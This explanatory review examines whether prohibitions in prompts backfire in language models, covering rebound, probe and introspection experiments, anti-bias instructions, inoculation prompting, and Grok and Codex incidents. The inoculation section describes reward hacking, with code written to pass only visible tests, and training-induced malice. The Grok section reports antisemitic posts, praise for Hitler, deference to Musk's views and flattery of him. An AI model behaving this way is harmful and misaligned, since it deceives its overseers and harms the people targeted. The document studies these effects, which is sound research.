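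At least five of the models (GPT-2, Pythia, Bloom, OPT and GPT-NeoX) never went through instruction tuning. For them, "do not mention sheep" is text to continue, and the word "sheep" may well appear again in a text that has just used it. The clear exception to the rebound was GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Mann and colleagues suggest that its synthetic training data or its architecture may explain this. Ordinary instruction tuning can't be the whole reason, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a substantial score. Size doesn't explain it either, because GPT-NeoX has the same number of parameters as GPT-OSS-20B and had one of the highest scores.

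A second experiment measured how sharply each model separates neutral from negative statements about the same thing. Rebound tended to last longer in models that separated them more sharply, with a correlation of about 0.44. If that figure comes from comparing nine models, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in four.

ReboundBench also lacks a control prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it. A prompt such as "There were sheep here last year. Write about animals on a farm", followed by the same filler, would show how much of the effect depends on the prohibition.

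### Attention heads that raise and lower the word

Mann and colleagues looked for a cause by disabling the more than 1,000 attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. The forbidden word becomes less likely when the disabled head normally raises its probability, and more likely when the head normally lowers it.

Most heads made almost no difference. Between 15 and 20 accounted for at least 80 percent of the rebound, and the most influential changed the word's score by up to 4 points. Heads in the first eight layers mostly lowered the word's probability. The heads that lowered it most were in layers 8 to 13, and those that raised it most were in layers 12 to 17. Counting even small effects, 29.7 percent of the heads lowered it and 26.7 percent raised it.

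Mann and colleagues describe this as the circuitry of ironic rebound. But a head that copies earlier words would make "sheep" more likely whether or not the prompt banned it, and a copy-suppression head like the one in GPT-2 would make it less likely in both cases. To find heads that respond to the prohibition, the researchers would have to disable the same heads in prompts that only mention sheep and compare the results.

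Rana found the main push towards the forbidden word in the last feed-forward layers, while Mann and colleagues found it in attention heads halfway through the model. The two studies used different models and different tasks. Rana's forbidden word is the right answer to a question, so the model would produce it from what it learned in training. In ReboundBench, the word is one of many animals that could appear on a farm, and the instruction supplies it. The first push may come from stored knowledge and the second from attention to the prompt, although neither study tests this.

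### Detecting a banned concept

Both studies track the probability of one word. Ramnauth and Scassellati instead asked whether a banned concept was detectable anywhere in the model's internal activity. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate whether a concept is present from the residual stream at a given layer. They trained the probes on sentences that contained a concept and similar ones that didn't, such as a sentence about a polar bear and one about a seal on the same frozen shore. They then applied the probes to Llama-3.1-8B under their five prompt conditions.

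The concept was easiest to detect when the prompt asked the model to include it, somewhat harder when the prompt banned it, and much harder when the prompt didn't mention it. Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for the strictest version of the white bear effect, in which a banned concept would be more active, and so easier to detect, than a requested one, but they didn't find it consistently.

How strongly a probe detects a banned concept depends on which tokens it reads. When one version averaged activity over every token, including those of the instruction, its score was up to 0.63 higher under a ban than with no mention, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stayed high through almost all the layers. But the instruction "Do not mention white bear" contains the words "white bear", so a probe that reads those tokens should detect the concept.

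A stricter test reads only the last token. In that test, the difference peaked at 0.28 in layer 3 and shrank in the deeper layers, whereas the score stayed high when the prompt asked the model to include the concept. This looks more like a model that represents the banned concept while reading the instruction and uses it less as it gets closer to answering.

In another condition, the prompt banned the concept without naming it, for instance by telling the model not to mention or allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The probes still detected the bear. Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated this test on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT with similar results. Operators therefore shouldn't expect that replacing a forbidden word with a description will keep the concept out of the model, even if it reduces copying of the word itself.

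Overall attention to the concept's tokens was slightly lower under a ban than under a request, but one head in layer 14 and several others showed the opposite pattern. Averaged over all heads, attention to the concept was not reliably higher under a ban on that concept than under a ban on something unrelated.

A probe shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. A model that checks its answer against a ban needs some record of what the ban covers, so the signal it detects could come from the process that keeps the forbidden word out of the answer. Ramnauth and Scassellati raise this possibility and say their results can't show whether it is correct.

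### Telling Claude not to think about aquariums

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave nine of Anthropic's Claude models an instruction like Wegner's about what to think. The prompt contained an ordinary sentence for the model to write, an instruction to write nothing else, and either "Think about aquariums while you write the sentence" or "Don't think about aquariums while you write the sentence".

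Lindsey measured the thought using a pattern of activity that stood for aquariums. To get this pattern, he recorded the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted its average activity for 100 other words. He then checked how closely the model's activity matched the pattern at each token of the copied sentence. For a baseline, he used the patterns for unrelated words that weren't in the prompt. The main comparison used 50 target words and 50 sentences.

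All nine models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In most of them, the representation was still above baseline when they were told not to. The gap between the two instructions tended to be larger in the older and less capable models, so these results give no evidence that more capable models are better at controlling a concept internally.

The difference shrank or disappeared when Lindsey replaced the instruction with a remark, such as "I don't often think about aquariums" and its positive counterpart. Promising a reward or a punishment for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. The models were evidently responding to whether the prompt encouraged or discouraged thinking about the word, not merely to a positive or negative word near "aquariums".

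In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the word's representation faded to the baseline by the last layer, even when the prompt told the model to think about the word. In the Claude 3 family, the oldest models, it was still above the baseline at that layer. Because the last layer determines the next token, Lindsey suggests that the older models retained something like an urge to say the word. The newer models held the concept in their middle layers without it affecting the sentence.

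Lindsey's baseline can't separate the effect of naming a word from the effect of forbidding it, because the prompt named the target word and none of the comparison words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 follow-up by Anthropic researchers on newer models, came closer to separating them. It used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For every token in the vocabulary, this lens estimates how much the activity in a given layer tends to raise the chance of producing that token, either immediately or later on. The lens can therefore detect words that a model is in a position to say but isn't about to say.

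The task was again to copy a sentence, such as one about a painting that hung crookedly on a wall. When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" and "lemon" appeared in the lens while the model was halfway through writing "crookedly". In the last few layers, the rest of the word replaced them.

The concept almost never appeared inside the model when the prompt gave no instruction about it. It sometimes appeared when the prompt said to ignore it, though far less often than when the prompt said to think about it. The ban therefore backfired, because backfire is defined by comparison with giving no instruction. The researchers compare this to the white bear effect.

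They also found that merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it. The other experiments lacked this mention-only control, which changes the interpretation. Naming the concept accounts for the increase in activation, and the instruction to ignore it reverses much of that increase. In the notation used for probabilities, PM − P0 is positive and P1 − PM is negative. The prohibition worked imperfectly, but nothing here suggests that it activated the concept more than the mention alone did.

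However, "don't think about" reduced a concept's presence less than "ignore" did. In a further test with 40 concepts, mostly famous names such as the Golden Gate Bridge, "don't think about" hardly seemed to work. The concept appeared among the lens's top five words at some point in nearly every trial, whether the prompt had asked for it or forbidden it. The test is lenient, since one appearance at any token in a wide range of layers is enough, but the results suggest that operators shouldn't treat different phrasings of a ban as interchangeable.

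In the same trials, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the lens 93 percent of the time under the ban, and "damn" 82 percent of the time. Neither ever appeared when the prompt asked for the concept. Before the model's later training, the rates under the ban were 17 and 30 percent. The researchers lean toward the view that the trained model detects its failure to suppress the thought, but they call this speculative because the instruction alone might bring up these words whether or not the suppression fails. A model could have learned from stories and jokes that people who try not to think of something usually fail.

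Both versions of the model copied the sentence perfectly in every trial, so the forbidden concept never appeared in the text even though it was active inside the model almost every time. Anthropic's summary of the research also explains that an active pattern for a word doesn't mean the model is saying it.

Keeping a word out is easy when copying a fixed sentence, because every token already has a right answer. A model writing freely has more chances to slip, and the concept could also influence its writing in less obvious ways. Still, the result shows that a model can represent a concept without saying it. That is enough to reject the common argument that a model must represent a concept to avoid it and will therefore tend to say it. The premise is probably true, and these measurements support it in several models, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In Rana's experiment, too, the model had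 to read each forbidden word in the prompt, and the ban still cut the probability of the words it was most likely to say by more than half.

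## Experiments on forbidding a stance or a trait

A forbidden word either appears in an answer or doesn't, but a stance lies on a scale, and a prohibition could move it in either direction. Suppose researchers score a model's political answers so that 0 is neutral and higher numbers are more progressive. Call the average score S₀ without an instruction and S₁ after "don't be woke". For a model that starts out somewhat progressive, three outcomes matter:

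- If S₁ is above S₀, the model became more "woke" and the instruction backfired.
- If S₁ is between 0 and S₀, the instruction worked, at least in part.
- If S₁ is below 0, the model went past neutral and took the opposite side.

A study that reports only the size of a bias can miss a change in its direction. A model that goes from +0.3 to −0.3 is as biased as before, although its politics have reversed. Going past neutral doesn't show that the model has adopted an opposed persona, because it may have overcorrected only on the subject the instruction mentioned. A persona would also change its answers on other subjects.

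### What researchers have tested so far

No published experiment seems to have compared forbidding a political stance or a personality trait in a prompt with giving no instruction. Operators do write such prohibitions. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) mentions a leaked prompt instructing xAI's model to "avoid any answers that are woke".

Experiments on stances and traits usually tell the model to adopt one rather than avoid it. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological bias in models, used system prompts that add a belief, including a version of Grok 4's prompt rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking for one of the Big Five personality traits generally strengthened it. The effect was clear for openness and neuroticism and weaker for conscientiousness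 and agreeableness. So a prompt can change a stance or a trait, but the effect of an instruction like "don't be neurotic" remains untested.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) provides some evidence about naming a stance without forbidding it. It compared matched questions that used the vocabulary of opposite sides in a political dispute. Open models' answers moved towards the side whose terms the question used, by an average of 0.88 points on the study's stance scale. Building one side's assumptions into the question moved them by 1.22 points.

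This complicates the idea that the word "woke" would make a model more progressive. Mostly critics use the word now, so by the same pattern it might pull answers towards their views. However, the study put its loaded terms in the question, and a word in a system prompt may have less influence.

The lack of direct tests has practical consequences. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, lets companies that sell models to US agencies demonstrate neutrality by disclosing the system prompt, among other documents. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) points out that this approach assumes that reading the prompt is enough to judge a model's neutrality. That assumption is wrong if an instruction like "don't be woke" can push a model past neutral.

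### Telling a model not to be biased

The closest available evidence comes from research on instructions that forbid bias, which have the same form as "don't be woke". Neutrality is easier to define for bias than for wokeness, because a fair model should treat two applicants alike if they differ only in race.

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. In one experiment, the model read about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber and had to say who wasn't comfortable using the phone. The story didn't include the answer, so picking the grandfather suggested a stereotype. Adding "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes" reduced the largest model's bias score by about 43 percent. Having the model also reason about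 how to avoid bias reduced it by about 84 percent.

Another experiment asked models to fill in pronouns for people in various occupations. Without an instruction, the models' use of female pronouns correlated at about 0.6 with the share of women in each job. When the prompt told the largest model to avoid gender stereotypes and the model reasoned first, the correlation fell to about zero. If the model had missed the "not", the correlation should have risen instead. The model was able to produce a higher correlation, and reached nearly 1 when the prompt asked it to match the employment statistics.

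In the third experiment, the model advised a law professor on whether to admit a student, and the researchers changed only the student's race. With no instruction, the 52-billion-parameter model was about 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white ones. With an instruction not to consider race, it overshot and was about 5 points more likely to admit Black students than white ones.

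The same instruction left the largest model's bias in place, removed it or reversed it, depending on how far the model's training on human feedback had gone. With the instruction, the model favoured white students by 15 points early in that training and Black students by 10 points at the end.

A persona could explain the reversal. People who warn against racial bias in admissions are often worried about bias against Black students, and the model may have adopted their outlook along with the rule. Or it may have had enough information to correct in the right direction but not by the right amount. The researchers didn't check whether the instruction changed the model's answers on other subjects, which could have helped to tell these explanations apart.

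Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the ability to correct bias on request appears at about 22 billion parameters. Liu, Xue and colleagues found it in models with 3.8 billion parameters after suitable safety training (*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, 2024), so the size threshold is not fixed.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Claude 2.0 about 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole. Without added instructions, the model favoured women and non-white people over white men and disfavoured people over 60. The researchers reduced these biases most by telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or that it should decide as if it had never seen the person's demographic details.

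These instructions reduced the average discrimination score to about 0.15 in log-odds. A score of that size would move a 50 percent chance of approval to about 54 percent. The model's decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with its original ones, so it hadn't reduced discrimination by giving everybody the same answer.

Those results come from old models, but they rule out any general law that naming a bias makes it worse.

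### When the instruction makes things worse

A measured backfire appears in one small open model, Gemma 2B. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had Gemma 2B and another small model, Llama 3.2 3B, judge invented applicants whose names suggested their race. For each set of qualifications, they compared the decisions for four races:

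BiasScore = 100 × average standard deviation of the four yes/no decisions

The score is 0 if race never matters and 50 if every set of qualifications gets two acceptances and two rejections. The prohibition in the table is "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion." The acceptance rates are approximate, calculated from the reported changes.

| Model and task | BiasScore without → with prohibition | Acceptance rate without → with |
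|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, admissions | 13.5 → 19.6 | 55% → 30% |
| Gemma 2B, hiring | 8.6 → 20.3 | 64% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, admissions | 14.2 → 0.9 | 52% → 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, hiring | 26.8 → 1.8 | 69% → 99% |

These scores mean that the applicant's name affected Gemma's hiring decisions for 17 to 20 percent of the profiles without the prohibition and 41 to 47 percent with it. Llama got its good scores by accepting nearly everyone, so they don't show that the prohibition worked.

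Gemma's backfire may have come from the instruction making the model stricter, not from naming race. If a model slightly favors some names, that changes the outcome only for borderline applicants. An instruction that makes the model stricter moves the cutoff and can put more applicants near it, even if the model favors those names no more than before. Telling the model not to discriminate by handwriting would have been a useful control, because it could make the model just as strict without naming race.

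In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) used a better definition of neutrality, the answer a model gives when race and gender are removed from the question (the "blind" answer). They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 on 65 decisions adapted from Tamkin and colleagues' questions. The table gives the average distance from the blind answer, in log-odds.

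| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind answers, although most reduced the differences between groups. For example, suppose the blind answer is 1.0, and the model gives a man 0.5 and a woman 1.5. If an instruction changes these to 3.0 and 3.2, the two answers are closer together but much further from 1.0.

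In this experiment, the instructions often made the models more likely to say yes to everyone. A persona could produce this kind of side effect, since the instructions never mentioned saying yes more often. The evidence for a persona is weak, though, because saying yes more often might simply be a way to avoid answers that seem unfair.

Some individual decisions reversed. In one scholarship question, Qwen slightly favoured women by default but favoured men after being told not to discriminate. With 65 questions and several instructions, a few reversals could happen by chance, so such examples are weak evidence of how common reversals are.

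The strength and wording of an instruction can change its effect. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) tested whether models recommend papers for their prestige. A mild instruction against relying on authority increased this bias in three leading commercial models, which changed their recommendations an average of 3.9 percentage points more often when the researchers swapped the prestige cues. The increase was statistically significant only for the three models together. The same instruction reduced the bias in the open models, and a strong instruction to put content first reduced it in all eight models.

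The strong instruction sounds like positive phrasing, but it was also more forceful, so the comparison doesn't show whether the content-first wording or the force caused the difference.

Backfire may be more likely when a prompt pushes against a model's existing preference. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) added cues to questions about medical-style triage, in which the model chooses whom to help. Where a model had a clear preference, cues pushing against it backfired 26.1 percent of the time and cues supporting it 13.1 percent. Chance should have produced the opposite pattern, since a preference that looks strong in one measurement tends to look weaker in the next. On a set of everyday dilemmas, however, cues backfired only 0.2 percent of the time. A prohibition such as "don't be woke" would also push against a preference if the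 model leaned that way, though the cues in this study weren't prohibitions.

### Realistic hiring decisions

An instruction can also work in a simple test and fail in a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés under names that suggested different races and genders. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The models showed almost no bias in the simple version, but bias appeared when they added details such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture.

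Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points when the prompt included details about Meta. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning, but returned when they were told to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

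Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were interacting with the anti-bias instructions, but when they removed those statements, the bias stayed about the same. They didn't remove the anti-bias instructions, which might have contributed to the bias by suggesting that the employer was concerned about discrimination against Black people and women. The experiment therefore shows that the instructions failed to prevent the bias, but not that they increased it.

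One of the instructions explicitly ruled out discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even when changing the name changed the decision, so an operator could not have found the problem by reading it. Editing the models' internal representations of race and gender worked better than the instructions, usually reducing the bias to below 1 percentage point. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) likewise found no prompt-based method that consistently stopped bias in the models it tested from carrying over to their prompted answers.

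### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Stronger evidence that instructions affect a model's character comes from training. In inoculation prompting, researchers add an instruction asking for an unwanted behaviour to the training examples, and remove it when they use the model. Surprisingly, the model then shows less of that behaviour than if it had been trained without the instruction.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained this way ordinarily learns both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

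One explanation involves how surprising the training examples are. Training reduces the quantity

loss = −log p(reply | prompt)

Suppose the model gives a Spanish reply a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The loss is then 4.6 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. Because the instruction already makes the Spanish reply likely, training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere.

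The same method works on character traits. Tan and colleagues trained models on three narrow datasets, including one of insecure code, that can make a model broadly malicious. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the malice that the models showed in later tests without that line, though they still wrote insecure code. A control prompt that resembled one of the successful instructions but didn't mention errors in the code did not have this effect.

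Tan and colleagues suggest an explanation similar to the one Marks and colleagues gave for insecure code. If the prompt already supplies the bad intent, the examples provide no new information about the assistant's usual character. This supports the persona selection account, at least for training.

In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four other kinds of unwanted behaviour. One was reward hacking, in which a model gets credit without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes only the tests it can see. Asking for such code during training made the model cheat less afterwards. In four out of five cases, the more strongly an instruction produced the bad behaviour before training, the better it tended to work as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

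This result is also the clearest reason not to apply the findings directly to system prompts. A line such as "You always speak in Spanish" makes a model speak Spanish while the line is in the prompt. It has the opposite effect only after training, once the line is removed. The findings therefore don't imply that telling a chatbot to be good will make it evil, or vice versa.

Training also gives a model thousands of examples of the behaviour itself, which an ordinary prompt doesn't, and the instruction changes what those examples imply about the assistant. A chatbot that is given the prompt "don't be woke" has no such examples to interpret. It may still infer a character from the instruction, but these experiments don't test that. They also used instructions that ask for a behaviour, not ones that forbid it.

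In a closer case, Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" could still make an inoculated model broadly malicious, although that line doesn't mention malice and wasn't in the training data. This happened only in a model that researchers had trained on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly argues that common remedies can hide bad behaviour until something in the context triggers it.

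Wichers and colleagues left reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own attempts, to future work. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examines reward hacking in that setting. Like their work, it concerns what a model learns in training, whereas a system prompt does not train the model.

### A four-way test of "don't be woke"

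A direct test would give the same model the same political questions under four conditions:

1. The prompt contains no instruction about politics.
2. The prompt mentions the word without a directive, as in "Some of the questions here contain the word 'woke'."
3. The prompt says "Don't be woke."
4. The prompt says "Give each side's best arguments on political questions."

Researchers would score the answers for progressive or anti-progressive views, and separately for traits that none of the prompts mention, such as contempt for universities, distrust of climate science or rudeness. The first condition is the baseline, so every account predicts the model's usual score there. The table shows how scores in the other conditions should differ from the baseline if the model starts out mildly progressive.

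| Account | "Woke" mentioned | "Don't be woke" | Request for balance | Traits not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model simply obeys | No change | Towards neutral | Towards neutral | No change |
| Copying | More progressive | More progressive, but no more than after a mention | No rise | No change |
| Misreading "not" | No change | Much more progressive, as if told to be woke | Towards neutral | As if told to be woke, after the ban only |
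| The rule suggests the behaviour is likely | No change | Slightly more progressive, mainly when writing as other people | Towards neutral, perhaps less fully | Little change |
| Waluigi effect | No change | Less progressive at first, more so later in some long conversations | Balanced at first, one-sided later in some | Hostility or dishonesty after the switch |
| Persona selection | Little change | Less progressive, possibly past neutral | Towards neutral | After the ban, those of someone who would welcome it |

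The copying row assumes that the word pulls answers towards progressive views. If it pulls them towards the views of its critics instead, as *Framing the Narrative* suggests it might, answers in both the second and third conditions should become less progressive. Without the mention-only condition, researchers could mistake this effect of the word for obedience or a persona.

Simple obedience and persona selection make similar predictions about politics, so researchers would need the scores for unnamed traits to tell them apart.

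The choice of political questions could easily spoil the result. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) found that an instruction-tuned model gave balanced answers to all 84 open-ended prompts, and argues that forced-choice tests can make a model appear to lean because they don't allow balanced answers. If a model is already neutral in ordinary answers, "don't be woke" has nothing to correct, and any drop in the score would move the model past neutral.

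The subject matter of a test also affects the score. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested 66 models on Swiss politics. The models scored centre-left on Smartvote, which asks about political positions, and closer to the centre on questions from national referendums. A fair test would therefore ask about both general principles and specific policies.

It would also need equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), the widely used Political Compass Test has 36 statements that lean right and 20 that lean left. If "don't be woke" merely made a model more inclined to agree, that test would show a shift to the right.

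Experiments need to score refusals separately from political positions, because otherwise a model that stopped discussing politics would appear to have become neutral. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) does this by recording whether a model answers as one measure and the position it takes as another.

A fifth condition would help separate the effect of the prohibition from the effect of what it reveals about the user. "Don't be woke" hints at the user's politics, and models often adapt their answers to those. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that one system did this on gun control even when the user had revealed no view on it. The extra prompt could say "The person you're talking to is a conservative" and give no instruction. If it produced the same changes as "don't be woke", including in the unnamed traits, the model might only be giving answers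 that a conservative user would probably like.

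## Cases from deployed chatbots

Without a test like that, people tend to argue from public incidents. In the most notorious one, in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler shortly after xAI added a line about "politically incorrect" claims to Grok's system prompt. Most of the well-known incidents are poor evidence of backfire, either because the prompt didn't forbid anything or because nobody compared the chatbot's behaviour with and without the prohibition.

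### Grok and "politically incorrect" claims

Grok replies in public to people who tag it on X, the social network that Elon Musk owns along with xAI. In May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to publish its prompts from then on, so outsiders can date many of the later changes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* together give this sequence:

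| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 6 July | xAI adds a line that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" |
| 7 July, 11 p.m. Pacific time | An update to separate code brings old instructions back into use |
| 8 July | Grok posts antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and xAI disables it after the update has been live for 16 hours |
| 9 July | Musk says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI replaces Grok 3 with Grok 4 |
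| 11 July | xAI apologises and gives Grok new instructions |
| 15 July | xAI brings back an earlier prompt that allows "politically incorrect" answers |

On 8 July, Grok replied to a troll account that had a Jewish surname and had mocked children killed in a flood. Grok remarked on the surname, and when a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, it named Hitler. It also adopted the name "MechaHitler".

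xAI traced the posts to the old instructions. It said it had run ablations, which means removing parts of a prompt to see which ones matter, and it blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI did not blame the line it had added by 6 July, although reports earlier that week had pointed to it.

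The timing fits xAI's account, since the newer line had been in place for at least a day before the old instructions returned. But xAI also had a reason to prefer this explanation, because stray code is less embarrassing than a line the company had chosen and would soon use again. Engadget's account of the statement includes no figures from the ablations. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about not being afraid to offend was missing from xAI's published prompt history, so outsiders couldn't easily repeat the ablations.

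Whichever line was responsible, it wasn't a prohibition. Telling Grok it "should not shy away from" politically incorrect claims gives it permission, and probably encouragement, to make them. If Grok had missed the "not" in that line or in "not afraid to offend", it would have become more cautious. It became less cautious, so misreading a negation can't explain what it did. Ironic rebound can't either, because the prompt hadn't asked Grok to suppress these views.

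The case is more relevant to the effect of naming a frame. "Politically incorrect" comes from the same political dispute as "woke", and the implied-persona theory would predict that a model adopts more of the associated outlook than the prompt requests. Grok's praise of Hitler went well beyond permission to make well-substantiated claims. However, the instruction to reflect the tone of a post is a simpler explanation for many of the replies, since some users were baiting Grok. It is a weaker explanation for the Nazi references that, according to Engadget, Grok made without users asking for them.

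A milder shift in Grok's politics is just as hard to attribute to one line of the prompt. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), published on the morning of 8 July, described an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental". An expert interviewed for the article blamed the newly published prompt. But the article appeared nearly nine hours after the old instructions were restored and gives no date for the answer, so Grok could have been using either set.

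### Rerunning Grok's old prompts

According to The Decoder, The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to answer, citing a lack of neutral statistics. Under a July prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, it replied that data associated the left with more violent incidents.

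By 11 July, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. The reporters also tested a business version that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. This version is close to a no-instruction baseline, which most cases lack. By that comparison, the prompts worked, moving Grok in the direction Musk had been asking for.

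The test compared whole prompts, though, and they differed in several ways. The July prompt also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, which could easily change an answer about political violence. The prompt from 11 July may even have lacked the words "politically incorrect", because The Decoder describes them as coming back on 15 July. If so, the shift to the right grew while the phrase was absent, and something else in the prompt must have been enough to sustain it.

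Reports disagree about whether Grok's prompt still permitted politically incorrect claims after xAI revised it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes a revised prompt that still permits them but requires "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* also found the permission in Grok 4's prompt after the changes of 15 July. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*, however, reports that the same update seemed to remove it. xAI kept more than one prompt file, so these reports may describe different files.

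A researcher could isolate the effect of the phrase "politically incorrect" by replacing the instruction that contains it with "State well-supported claims even when they are unpopular" and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The new instruction gives much the same permission without calling the claims politically incorrect. If Grok moved to the right, or became hostile about subjects that neither prompt mentions, only under the original wording, the phrase would be the likely cause.

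### A rule against following Elon Musk's opinions

A week after the Hitler posts, xAI wrote a real prohibition that named the behavior it was trying to prevent. Users had found that Grok 4 often looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, though its system prompt contained no instruction to do so. When Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok did the same for questions about abortion and the First Amendment, but not when asked for the best type of mango.

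xAI explained that Grok 4 knew who had built it and tried to match the company's views when asked for its own. By 13 July, the prompt included a note that this was not the policy xAI wanted and that a fix to the model itself was in the works. Two days later, xAI added that responses must come from Grok's independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Willison (2025) picked this out as the most relevant change.

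The line combines a prohibition with positive phrasing, and it names Musk in a prompt where his name might otherwise not have appeared. If naming him were enough to cause backfire, Grok should have searched for his posts more often after the line was added. xAI described the problem as mitigated, but none of the reports gives a before-and-after count. Because Grok's log showed its search queries, a researcher could easily have asked it the same questions with and without the line and counted how often it searched for Musk's posts.

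Such a test would also need to word its questions the same way each time. Grok gave a fuller answer with a range of sources when a question about whom to support began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you", so the effect of a small change in wording could be mistaken for an effect of the prohibition.

In November 2025, users reported that Grok ranked Musk above other famous people in almost any category. The Express Tribune's *Grok AI makes bizarre claims* (2025) lists comparisons involving fitness and intelligence. The July prohibition may not explain this flattery, because by then Grok 4's public system prompt no longer named Musk, according to *Grok says Elon Musk is better than basically everyone except Shohei Ohtani* (2025). The prompt had only the milder note about citing its creators' public remarks. The same article suggests that Grok had other instructions about him, since it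 didn't flatter everybody. Praising Musk is also different from adopting his opinions, so the episode doesn't show whether the July prohibition worked.

xAI handled the "MechaHitler" problem without naming it. Grok had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the web, found jokes about its own posts and repeated the name. The new instruction told it not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching in those cases. A prompt that said "never call yourself MechaHitler" would have introduced the name into every conversation. xAI later appended "even when asked" to its instruction, which suggests that the first version left a gap, but the company doesn't appear to have compared the two ways of writing it.

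### OpenAI's goblins

In April 2026, people reading the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found a prohibition on mentioning certain creatures. As quoted by Willison (2026), it began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and made an exception for creatures that were unambiguously relevant. According to Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'*, the line appeared twice in the prompt. Meanwhile, users were complaining that GPT-5.5, the model behind Codex, kept mentioning goblins.

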